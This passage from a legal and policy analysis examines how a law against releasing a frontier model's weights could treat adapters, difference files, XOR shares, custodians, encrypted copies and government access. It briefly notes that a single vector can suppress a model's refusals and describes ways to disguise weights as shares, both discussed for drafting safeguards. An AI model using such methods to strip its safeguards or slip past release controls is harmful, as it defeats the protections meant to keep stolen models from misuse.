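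OpenAssistant used a related operation, XOR, which compares two files bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. A user with Meta's original files could apply the XOR file to restore the fine-tuned model exactly, then check the result against published hashes.

These groups could say that they had not distributed Meta's weights. But the restriction did little to limit who could use the models, because a leaked copy of LLaMA was "in wide circulation", according to the European Open Source AI Index's entry on StableVicuna, another model released as a difference. Combining the files required no training. For the Vicuna model with 13 billion weights, it took about 60 GB of memory. In June, Vicuna's developers switched to publishing merged weights.

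The subtraction also works in reverse:

new model = old model + difference

old model = new model − difference

Anyone who has the difference and one of the models can therefore compute the other. If someone had posted the finished Vicuna model along with the difference, readers could have recovered LLaMA, apart from small rounding errors. Adapters have the same property, as Hu and colleagues point out, because subtracting BA from a merged model gives back the original W.

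Suppose M's developer openly published an earlier model with the same dimensions and then trained M from it. Hardly any number in a file of the differences between the two models' weights would be one of M's weights, but anyone with the file could reconstruct M by downloading the earlier model and adding the differences to its weights.

If the hospital instead published the difference between M and its own version, nobody could use the file while both models stayed secret. But if either model leaked, anyone who had it could use the file to compute the other. A regulator therefore can't judge a difference file without knowing what else recipients have.

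### Layers, embedding tables and experts

A fragment contains some of M's actual weights. For example, M's embedding table might store a list of 16,384 numbers for each of 128,000 tokens. That is about 2.1 billion weights, which take up 4.2 GB, or 0.5% of M. Someone with only this table might learn which words M represents similarly, but couldn't use it to generate text.

One layer has almost 4 billion weights and takes up about 8 GB. It turns one list of numbers into another, and the result means little without the other layers. Someone building a similar model might save some work by starting from M's layers, much as Meta started from Llama 3.1-8B to make a smaller model. But they would need many layers and further training, so a single layer would probably help little.

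In a mixture-of-experts model, which weights are released can matter more than how many. The 32.1 GB copy of Qwen3-30B with half of its experts removed still works because it includes everything outside the experts, such as the embedding table and the router that decides which experts process each token. The removed experts take up another 29 GB, nearly half of the full model, but can't run on their own. A law against releasing more than 40% of a model's weights would cover both files.

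### Shares that are meaningless alone

Shares are a worse problem for a percentage threshold. Suppose somebody generates 800 GB of random bits and combines them with M's files by XOR. With only four bits, the calculation could be:

- M's bits: 1011
- random bits: 0110
- result of XOR: 1101

Applying the random bits to the result gives 1011 again. Someone who has only the result learns nothing about M, because every possible original is equally likely. The random file alone also reveals nothing about M. The two shares together restore all of M, but each contains 0% of it, so neither would meet a percentage threshold.

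The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. It can, for example, split a file into ten shares so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. M's developer might use it for security, keeping the shares in separate buildings. A share is therefore not suspicious in itself, and the law has to account for who can bring enough of them together.

One of the shares could also be an ordinary public file. In the closest documented example, OpenAssistant's release, LLaMA was the other share. If someone combined M with a large public archive by XOR and posted the result, that one upload would release M, and the archive's publisher would have done nothing wrong.

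### How copyright and export law treat parts

British copyright law restricts copying the whole of a work or "any substantial part" of it. Courts consider the importance of the part as well as its length. The US Supreme Court also considered importance in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). A magazine had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, and the Court rejected its fair-use defence partly because those words were essentially "the heart of the book".

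A judge can read 300 words and see why they matter, but can't do the same with a layer of M, so a test of importance for weights would have to depend on what the released part lets a recipient do. Even under that test, a random share of the weights would contain no important part.

Export law treats components in several ways. BIS controls encryption components by function, covering those "providing the means or functions necessary" for information security. It allows some shipments of these components without a licence if they are worth no more than $500, but has no such allowance for complete systems. It also controls the technology to develop or produce some computer assemblies that combine processors, if the processors' total performance exceeds a limit.

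The test of function and the test of combined performance would both work for weights, but a price limit would not, because a difference file costs almost nothing to make and has no obvious market price.

### Whether the diffusion rule settled the question

The diffusion rule did not settle how to treat adapters, fragments or shares, which neither ECCN 4E091 nor its notes mentioned. Read literally, the entry's phrase "any value learned during training" includes a single weight of M. It could also include a 26-byte adapter for M, since the adapter's numbers are learned in further training of a listed model. M's developer would then have needed a licence to email those 13 numbers to Brazil. On a narrower reading, the heading referred to a model's parameters as a set.

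By contrast, the literal wording might not have covered difference files. Their numbers come from subtraction, so an exporter could have argued that they were not "learned" during training. BIS could have answered that it controlled the information in whatever form it was sent. The wording therefore applied more clearly to one harmless weight than to an 800 GB file from which anyone could restore M.

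Elsewhere in the diffusion rule, BIS did deal with parts and totals. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, approved data centres needed permission to train listed models "in whole or in part" in certain countries, and had to add up small investments from certain countries when the investors acted in concert. A separate exception for small chip exports capped each recipient's yearly total.

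BIS came closest to adding up fragments of weights in its security conditions for data centres. If an interface could send out enough data for someone to extract a model's weights within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, well-secured API. For M, that threshold is about 51 kilobytes per second. But this duty applied to those storing M and did not affect which files ECCN 4E091 controlled. An exporter could have argued that BIS could have written "in part" for weights and chose not to. BIS could have replied that "any value" made those words unnecessary.

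### Four possible rules

A drafter could forbid release of any part of a covered model, of a substantial part, or of anything that materially helps someone reconstruct or run it. The law could also count separate releases together. The table applies these rules to the cases above, using 20% of the weights as the threshold for a substantial part.

| What someone publishes | Any part | At least 20% | Material help | Material help, adding up releases |
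|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for M while M is secret | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same adapter after M has leaked | Arguably covered | Not covered | Covered, because it gives a new working version | Covered |
| Difference between M and a public model | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| One layer of 100 | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Counts towards a total |
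| Half of the experts, with everything else needed to run them | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A tenth of M's files, when nine other people publish the rest | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered if they act together |
| One of two random shares | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered until the other is available | Covered if the same people publish both |
| A plot of a few weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

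The "any part" rule is the easiest to understand, and it would stop ten people from each posting a tenth of M. But it covers harmless fragments and still doesn't cover random shares. The 20% rule allows small fragments, so it also allows the ten-person scheme.

The material-help rule gives the most sensible results, although someone has to decide how much help is material. A regulator could estimate how much of M's original training compute the file would save a skilled recipient. This estimate is easy for a difference file, which saves all of that compute, but difficult for a few layers. The rule should also apply only to numerical values taken or computed from a model, because the mandate isn't meant to cover things like a paper on M's architecture, which might also help a competitor.

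The definition suggested for hosted services already covers "enough information to reconstruct a substantial part" of the weights. It would cover difference files more clearly with this addition:

> Information is enough if a recipient could use it together with anything that the recipient holds or can readily obtain.

The law would need another sentence to cover adapters, because applying one to a leaked copy of M produces a new version without reconstructing the original. It could treat publishing an adapter as publishing the combined model whenever the public can obtain the base model.

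### Adding up releases

For a single publisher, the law can count everything that publisher has made available. The count shouldn't restart each year, as the BIS cap on small chip exports did, because people can keep the files they download. With a yearly limit of 20%, M's developer could publish the whole model in five years.

The changes made by small adapters can also add up. *BoostLoRA* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly trains a small adapter on the problems the model still gets wrong and merges it into the base model before the next round. In one set-up, each round trains only 12 numbers. If the law applied only to releases above a minimum size, it would exempt each round's adapter when released separately.

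Someone can learn more from several complete models together than from each alone. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that a base model's original weights can be recovered from a few models fine-tuned from it with low-rank adapters. A regulator who exempts safer versions of M should therefore consider all the published versions together before approving another.

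Adding up the acts of different people is harder. If ten colleagues agree to post a tenth of M each, the law can treat them as a group, much as BIS did with investors acting in concert. If they have never met, the first person to post a layer can't predict what the others will do, so it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for the whole model. The last person may know that the other 99 layers are already public. Liability could depend on that knowledge:

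> A person who publishes part of a covered model is responsible for the whole if they act with others to make it available, or if they know or have reason to know that their part will complete a working copy.

The same principle would protect someone who publishes a random file without knowing that another person has used it to disguise M. For private transfers, the regulator would have to consider which recipients could pool their parts, since ten named companies that each hold a tenth of M can restore it without publishing anything.

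### An exemption for research artefacts

Researchers who study how models work often publish numbers taken or computed from those models. One example is a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour, such as to make its answers more polite. For M, which has a width of 16,384, a steering vector would take up about 33 kilobytes. It works like a bias, one of the kinds of parameter that BIS named in ECCN 4E091, although researchers often compute steering vectors without training them.

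A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal signals into features that people may be able to interpret. One with a million features for a layer of M would have about 33 billion numbers, 8% as many as M, but none of them would be M's weights. Under a rule that compared the size of a published file with M's, publishing this research tool would count as a larger release than publishing four of M's layers.

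An adapter can be a research tool. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B on 1,000 examples of reasoning. The adapter was a pair of vectors for each matrix, with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model. Because its rank was 1, each pair produced a single signal that researchers could read while the model ran. Publishing such an adapter lets others check the findings.

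A broad "any part" rule, particularly one that also covered adapters and other values computed from a model, could forbid all of this. It would certainly cover a figure in a paper that showed 10,000 of M's weights as coloured squares, although that is only one weight in 40 million. The rule would mostly affect safety researchers at M's developer and approved evaluators, because few other people could study a closed model's weights or internal signals. An exemption could read:

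> A person does not release a covered model by publishing values taken or computed from it to describe, measure or explain it, unless those values would materially help someone reconstruct the model or produce a new working version of it.

The last condition is needed because researchers have shown that a single vector can sometimes suppress a model's refusals. While M is secret, the public can't use such a vector, so publishing it would be exempt. After a leak, the vector could let anyone with a stolen copy run M without its safeguards. Researchers could still publish their findings and withhold the vector.

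## Transfers to cloud partners, evaluators and governments

Companies that sell hosted access to a large model often run it on other companies' machines. M's developer might rent a data centre, let a cloud company resell M, or install a copy for a customer whose network has no internet connection. A ban on every transfer would outlaw these arrangements, so a non-release mandate has to specify who may hold a copy and what they may do with it.

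### Who holds the copies today

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock is available. The developer delivers its model to AWS, and Bedrock makes a "deep copy" inside those accounts of the developer's software for running and training the model. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it can't see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers.

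If M's developer sold M this way in ten regions, Amazon would probably hold at least ten copies that the developer couldn't open. The developer couldn't watch for misuse either. According to AWS, some developers require Amazon to have people review how customers use the developers' models, and the developers don't see the content. A developer can therefore hand part of its safety work to the host by contract.

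The document on data protection doesn't disclose who holds the encryption keys to the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" approach to securing the data customers send and receive. Amazon's staff may also be unable to read the weights, but this description doesn't establish that.

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud has described OpenAI's models as running in Microsoft's own environment, separate from the services OpenAI operates. Google resells Anthropic's models through its cloud. The contracts that determine who may read the weights are mostly private.

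Some customers have copies of a model on their own premises. Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in customers' buildings, including servers cut off from the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three national laboratories. An organization that runs a model on its own isolated computer has the model's files on site, regardless of who owns them under the contract.

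Government testing institutes have generally tested models through an API, without receiving a copy of the weights. Developers have sometimes switched off their filters for these tests. An evaluator who wants to study M's internal signals, or test how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, needs more access. M's developer can provide it without handing over the weights, by offering hosted fine-tuning or by letting the evaluator work on a computer in the developer's building.

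### Possession, reading and passing on

These recipients differ in whether they possess M's weights, can read them, and have the right to pass them on. A recipient possesses the weights if the files are on hardware it controls. It can read them if it can get them in a usable form, usually because it has the decryption key. It has the right to pass them on if it has permission to give somebody else a copy.

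| Arrangement | Who has the files | Who can read the weights | What the recipient may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup, with the key at M's developer | Cloud company | Developer | Nothing |
| M resold through a cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company, unless its hardware prevents it | Nothing, unless the contract allows it |
| Sealed server at a customer's site | Customer | Nobody at the site, if the seal holds | Nothing |
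| Copy on a classified network | Government agency | Government agency | Depends on the agreement and the law |
| Tests through the developer's API | Developer | Developer | The evaluator has no copy to pass on |

A law based only on possession would treat the encrypted backup as a release. If the law considered only who can read the weights, it would ignore the sealed server until somebody broke into it. A law that considered only the right to pass them on would let M's developer lend readable copies to 500 companies, as long as each contract forbade sharing. The definition of a custodian should therefore restrict all three powers:

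> A custodian is a person who holds the weights of a covered model for hosting, storage, testing or another purpose that the regulator has approved, in a facility that meets the required security standard. A custodian may read the weights only as far as that purpose requires, and may give them only to the developer or to another custodian.

The developer should not be able to appoint custodians by itself, or it could name every customer a custodian. Each added custodian also raises the total risk of a leak, even if all of them are careful. A regulator could keep a register of custodians and refuse any applicant that could do its work equally well through hosted access. The regulator's approval could cover a custodian's staff as a group, as the June 26 exemption for Anthropic's trusted partners did, according to Mayer Brown.

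A custodian who breaks these conditions should be responsible for the breach. M's developer should share that responsibility if it knew, or should have known, that the custodian did not meet the standard.

### Encrypted copies in export law

Export law already treats some possession as harmless. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology is not an export if it meets four conditions:

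- the technology is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it;
- the encryption meets a federal standard called FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

"End-to-end" means that the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means of decryption. The sender and recipient can be the same. M's developer could therefore encrypt the 800 GB in Virginia, keep the key, and store the file in Dublin without this counting as an export. If an Irish technician copied the encrypted file, that would not be a release under export law either, because the ability to access properly encrypted technology does not count as one.

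The exclusion fails if the developer lets the cloud company hold the key. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carve-Out* (2020) quotes Ryan Heidorn, a security consultant, on the parallel rule for arms exports. He explained that a company may use a commercial service, but that encryption is end-to-end only "when you, as an organization, hold the decryption keys".

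When a file is properly encrypted, export law controls the key rather than the file. Under section 734.19, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reproduces it, anyone who would need authorization to send the technology needs comparable authorization to send the "access information" if they know that sending it would result in an unauthorized release. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a developer could release all of M by texting someone the key. A note extends the section to object code, so a developer can't avoid the requirement by arguing that weights are object code.

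A non-release mandate should be stricter about who receives the encrypted file. Otherwise, M's developer could leave an encrypted copy on a public server and argue that it had exported nothing. If the key leaked a year later, everyone who had downloaded the file would immediately have M. The file and the key work like the two random shares described earlier, except that the key is tiny. The mandate could require every holder of an encrypted copy to be a custodian, with lighter duties for those who don't have the key.

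### What changes when the host runs the model

Encryption protects M on a disk or during a transfer, but the processors need the unencrypted weights to calculate an answer. When a cloud company runs M in Dublin in the ordinary way, its machines hold both the weights and the key.

Section 734.18 is then of little help. If the cloud company is a third party, the developer has given it the means of decryption and loses the exclusion. If the cloud company is the intended recipient, the exclusion may cover the file transfer, but the developer needs authorization to hand over the key. The arms-export rules more explicitly treat using a key to decrypt data located abroad as a release, according to a comparison on JD Supra. The eCFR text also restricts who may be the "intended recipient" of an encrypted file.

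Confidential computing is a way to let a host run a model without reading it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor contains a secret key, which its manufacturer vouches for.
2. When the host starts the server, the processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it.
3. M's developer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it has approved.
4. If they match, the developer sends M's key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the processor.
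5. The processor decrypts M in a protected part of its memory, which the host's staff and operating system can't read.

If the host changes the software, the hash changes and the developer withholds the key. The developer can also refuse to send the key the next time the server starts.

Section 734.18 does not mention confidential computing, and it is arguable whether the section covers such a server in Dublin. M's developer could claim to be both sender and recipient, with the protected memory as its "security boundary". BIS could answer that the decrypted weights are now in Ireland, on another company's machine, and that a security boundary normally means a company's own network.

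Sealed hardware protects well against a curious employee at an honest host, but less well against a host that wants the weights. Such a host can attack a server in its own building for months, and researchers have defeated several of these designs by attaching equipment to the memory. A mandate could give lighter duties to custodians that use sealed hardware, but it should not let M's developer ship sealed servers to anyone it likes, for the same reason that it shouldn't treat an encrypted model inside a phone app as hosted access.

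### Which recipients the diffusion rule allowed

The diffusion rule's exception for companies from allied countries was called licence exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). It let exporters send them listed weights without applying for a licence first. For weights, the text in AGORA sets three tests:

- the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 listed allies;
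- the recipient is not located in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo;
- the facility that stores the weights meets paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of a list of security guidelines, supplement no. 10 to part 748.

An American cloud company could therefore have hosted M in São Paulo without a licence if its data centre met the guidelines, but a Brazilian company in the same city would have needed a licence, subject to a presumption of denial. BIS explained that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

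The rule's preamble and regulatory text are inconsistent on AIA, as they are on other matters. In one passage of the preamble, BIS described a separate route for recipients located in listed countries without mentioning storage conditions. The first sentence of the regulatory text limits that route to chips and related software and technology. On the most natural reading, a company in Berlin therefore had to meet the storage conditions too.

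The headquarters test is also ambiguous. The regulatory text allows an export if the recipient *or* its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country, but BIS wrote in the preamble that AIA is unavailable if *either* is headquartered elsewhere. The two versions give different results for a subsidiary when only one of the two companies is headquartered in a listed country. The table shows the results for recipients that meet the storage conditions.

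| Recipient of M | Regulatory text, read literally | Limit stated in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo office of a German company | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subsidiary with headquarters in São Paulo and a German parent | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Subsidiary with headquarters in Berlin and a Brazilian parent | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Shanghai office of a German company | Not allowed | Not allowed |

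BIS almost certainly did not intend the literal result in the third row, since a Brazilian company could have obtained M by opening a subsidiary in Berlin. Requiring both headquarters to be in listed countries would prevent that, but it would also exclude the subsidiary in the second row, which a German parent controls. A drafter concerned with who controls the recipient could test only where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

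AIA was weakest in controlling whether recipients could pass copies on. Buyers of chips had to sign a certificate promising not to transfer them to companies outside the listed countries. The regulatory text did not require any such promise from recipients of weights. Anyone who sent the weights on to another country still needed a licence or an exception, but the recipient might not have known this. A custodian who had signed a written agreement could not claim ignorance of the requirement.

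### The storage conditions

Paragraph 14 sets the basic security requirements for the data centre. The data centre must meet security controls from the US standards institute, NIST, at the level the government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, plus nine named controls. An accredited outside assessor must certify compliance every year. The operator must treat the weights as information of the highest sensitivity, detect tampering, and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The core server areas must have no windows, and the site needs a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

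Paragraph 15 covers computer security. The operator must follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems and keep logs of use, including use through outside APIs and fine-tuning tools. It must store the weights on devices that no other organization uses. It must work out how fast each connection to the weights needs to send data, monitor the connection, and cap it at that rate. Paragraph 15 also contains the six-month extraction test described earlier.

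Paragraph 18 requires the operator to vet everyone who has access to the data centre or its systems. The operator should deny unescorted access to anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or for an organization on certain American sanctions lists. Former employees of ordinary companies from those countries need extra vetting. The operator must also run a programme to detect insider threats.

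BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026 to comply with these paragraphs, eight months longer than for most of the rule. The paragraphs would be a reasonable starting point for a custodian's duties because they address both outside attackers and disloyal staff. Some parts would be hard to apply to existing clouds. Amazon, for example, gives each developer a separate account, but accounts separate developers only in software. Whether this would satisfy paragraph 15 depends on whether developers share the underlying storage devices.

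The conditions would also exclude most independent evaluators. A non-profit with ten researchers can't pay for a windowless data centre with guards. It could rent space in one or work at the developer's site, where the developer might be able to see which tests it ran. A lower standard for evaluators would protect their independence, but thieves would target them first. Confidential computing in a third party's data centre may be the best compromise, since neither the evaluator nor the developer would control the machine.

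### Red flag 28 and foreign staff

A cloud company can also end up with weights that nobody sent it, because its customers train models on its machines. BIS addressed this in red flag 28, its warning to cloud companies. It applied when a company provided computing services to help train a listed model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries.

BIS gave the example of a cloud company in the United States that trains a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign corporation and then hands over the weights. This transfer happens inside the United States, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send the weights to its parent. If the parent had no licence, the cloud company might have "aided and abetted" a violation. The cloud company was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either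 apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the red flag as covering a cloud company that supplies model weights to a customer, who then uses them to train a listed model. In the regulatory text, however, the provider supplies computing, and the risk comes from the weights that result from the training.

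Asking about a customer's plans is a weak safeguard, since a dishonest customer will say it has none. The provider may not know that a customer is training a listed model, because it rents out processors and doesn't necessarily see what customers run on them. But asking creates a record, and a provider that never asked would find it harder to claim ignorance. Under a mandate, returning new weights to the customer that trained them should not count as a release, since that customer is the developer. The provider's main duty would be to delete its own copies or register as a custodian.

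The preamble words the exemption for permanent regular employees more broadly, covering all "persons employed by" companies from listed countries. A foreign contractor who repairs servers for a few weeks at a California data centre would fit the preamble's wording but not the regulatory text. Paragraph 18 vets people by their past employers. Under it, an American who once worked for a Chinese ministry should not have unescorted access, while a Chinese citizen who has only worked for German companies could have it. A mandate could adopt this approach, since past employers are better evidence of a person's loyalties than a passport, though it may wrongly exclude someone who left a government job in protest.

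### Mergers and bankruptcies

A custodian can be sold while the files stay where they are. Suppose a German cloud company lawfully holds M in Berlin, and a Brazilian company buys the German company. The EAR require a licence for some transfers within a foreign country, and define such a transfer as a change in an item's end user or end use. M's developer could argue that the end user is still the same German company, but BIS could argue that the user has changed in substance, because the new parent can order the subsidiary to hand over the weights.

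The diffusion rule tested for foreign ownership and influence in paragraph 13 of the same guidelines, but the test applied to specially approved data centres and was not a condition for AIA. China's interim rules are clearer on this point because they require a company to register when a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. A mandate could likewise treat a change of control as a transfer to the new owner. The buyer would then need approval before the sale closed, and a custodian without that approval would have to return or delete the weights before the sale.

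If a custodian goes bankrupt, its creditors should not be able to sell M's weights, because the weights belong to M's developer. But the custodian may own the disks that hold them, and a liquidator could auction those disks. Security staff may also leave when their pay stops. If the developer alone holds the key, it can destroy the key to make the stored copies useless, without relying on a bankrupt company to erase every backup. The law could also give the developer or the regulator a right to enter the data centre and remove any readable copies.

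The bankruptcy of M's developer is a harder case, since M may be the developer's most valuable asset. Creditors will want the highest bid, which might come from a buyer that could never qualify as a custodian. The mandate should bind a liquidator as it bound the developer and allow a sale only to a buyer the regulator has approved. This would lower the price, but lenders could take the restriction into account when they first lend.

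### Governments that want their own copy

A foreign government may want to buy a copy of M and run it on its own territory, so that it could keep using the model if the developer or the US government cut off hosted access. In June 2026, Lutnick's first letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, including any allied governments that were using them.

This is also the reason to hesitate. The buyer paid for independence, which it doesn't have if M's developer can withdraw the copy. But without that power, the developer loses the control that justified the mandate. Sealed hardware doesn't resolve the conflict, because somebody has to hold the key and whoever holds it controls the copy.

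Some of these sales of M might not have needed a licence under the diffusion rule. AIA was not limited to "private sector" users, unlike a separate exception for chip manufacturing, so a German ministry could have argued that it qualified as an "entity" with its headquarters in Germany. A Brazilian ministry would have needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial.

A regulator that allows a sale to a foreign government has few ways to enforce its conditions afterwards. Foreign states are largely immune from suit in American courts, and a fine would do little to deter them. The buyer's promises would have to be in an agreement between governments. The diffusion rule relied on such agreements for some foreign data centres and let the United States revoke a centre's approved status if either side withdrew. Revocation stops the next shipment of chips, but it can't retrieve weights. A government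 that wants M mainly for reliability might accept a promise of continued service instead of the weights, perhaps from an approved custodian running several data centres in that country.

### Demands from courts and regulators

A judge may order M's developer to produce the weights, for instance in a copyright case about what M has memorized. American civil courts can make a party produce things in its "possession, custody, or control". M's developer controls the weights even when only a cloud company has them. The other side could also subpoena the cloud company. Obeying the order should not count as a release, but the law can limit how the developer obeys. The court could let experts inspect M at the developer's site, as courts often do with secret source code, or appoint a custodian to hold a copy until the case ends.

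Regulators may have similar powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means", including source code. Such a request could extend to weights if testing through an API were not enough. If an American mandate forbade the transfer, the developer could not comply with both laws. The mandate could avoid this conflict by letting the American regulator approve the Commission's testers as custodians, or by offering them supervised access at an approved site.

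A foreign court might instead order the cloud company in Dublin to hand over M without telling anyone abroad. A custodian that holds no key can give up only an encrypted file, but one that runs M in the ordinary way could be forced to give up the weights themselves. Its agreement should require it to warn the developer and contest the order where local law allows. The regulator should also consider a country's law before letting a custodian store readable copies there. Paragraph 14 required procedures against the seizure of chips but did not mention orders to copy weights.

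### Broad and narrow government exemptions

The EAR contain a licence exception for governments, called GOV. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lists American agencies and personnel and "agencies of cooperating governments" among those the exception covers.

It is unclear whether GOV applied to model weights. In the preamble to the diffusion rule, BIS called AIA the only exception available for them. But section 740.2, which limits exceptions for exports to China, much of the Middle East and some other places, still allows GOV for weights sent there, though only the part about the American government. M's developer could therefore probably have sent M to an American embassy in one of those countries. Section 740.2 did not restrict exports to Britain in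 this way. An exporter could have argued that the part of GOV about cooperating governments let it send M to a British testing institute, but BIS would have cited its preamble in response.

A mandate that exempted every government body would have some advantages. Intelligence agencies may need to run M on classified networks and can't tell the developer or an ordinary regulator what they ask it. During a cyberattack, an agency might not have time to apply for approval. Testing institutes could fine-tune M themselves to find out what a thief could do with it, without depending on a company that wants a good result. Governments also have long experience guarding secrets and can prosecute officials who leak them.

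"Government" includes town councils, public universities and, on some definitions, state-owned companies. Each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak, even at a security agency. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. The following month, attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. An agency with its own copy of the model could also remove the safeguards and logs, and no one outside could check how it used the model.

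A narrower exemption would name the agencies and purposes it covers, much as section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act does. Each agency would have to meet the custodian's security standard, and inspectors with security clearances would check compliance instead of the ordinary regulator. This would preserve secrecy without giving every public body a copy. For emergencies, the law could let a named minister approve a transfer at once and require a review within days. The broad exemption would be better only if the government couldn't predict which agencies would need M, but it can add an agency to a list quickly.

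### When a government shares or publishes the weights

Suppose a testing institute gives its copy of M to a counterpart in an allied country, which passes it to a contractor. Each transfer might seem reasonable to the official who made it, but M's developer would no longer know who had the weights. American intelligence agencies mark some documents "originator controlled", which means a recipient may not pass them on without the originating agency's consent. A mandate could apply the same rule to weights and let the regulator consent on the developer's behalf.

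A government might also publish M deliberately, perhaps because it believes that the public should have the model. The words "no person shall release" might not stop an American agency. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. Freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets from requests by the public, but the mandate should exempt weights expressly so that no agency has to litigate the point. It should also name the government in the prohibition:

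> An agency that receives the weights of a covered model holds them as a custodian. It shall not publish them, and it may give them to another agency, a contractor or a foreign government only if the regulator has approved that recipient as a custodian.

An American statute can't prevent a foreign government from publishing its copy of the weights. The regulator has to weigh that possibility before the sale, and the developer should not be liable for a publication that follows an approved transfer.

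## Vagueness and free speech limits on the definition

In the United States, M's developer could answer a charge of releasing weights by asking a court to strike down the ban. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no real standard for enforcing it. It is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the conduct the government may ban. A prior restraint is an official order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, instead of punishing it afterwards.

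The vagueness doctrine applies to any criminal law. The other two doctrines help the developer only if publishing weights is speech that the First Amendment protects. If it is, the outcome depends on how strictly the court reviews the ban. Under strict scrutiny, which courts usually apply to laws that target what people say, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

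### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, both as source code (the form that people write and read) and in a paper. The State Department refused permission, and he sued. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed on narrower grounds, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint because the rules set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let courts review a refusal.

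The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the opinion is not binding. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled, while SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that regulators loosened the rules and the case ended years later on a technicality.

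Specialists also disagree about what the panel decided on object code (the executable form). *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the panel found that object code is not protected expression. Rozenshtein says the panel expressly declined to decide, which is the better reading of the opinion. This matters because opponents of protecting weights as speech compare them to object code.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website challenged the federal export rules that restricted it. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid, because the government had since relaxed them.

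A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court treated the program as speech but found that the order was aimed at the program's function. *Corley* is probably the best precedent for a law against releasing weights, since the ban on publication survived even though the First Amendment applied. But people had written the programs in all three cases, and none of the courts considered model weights, which a computer learns in training.

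### Whether weights are speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the most developed case for First Amendment protection. He separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which he calls data. A language model's weights encode a large body of human speech that the developer has selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so the weights reflect a point of view. He concludes that laws on the size or distribution of language models must survive strict scrutiny, but he doesn't claim this for models of protein folding or Go.

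In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) makes the related argument that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, both because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. This would be of limited help to M's developer, since the public could still receive M's answers through the hosted service under a non-release mandate.

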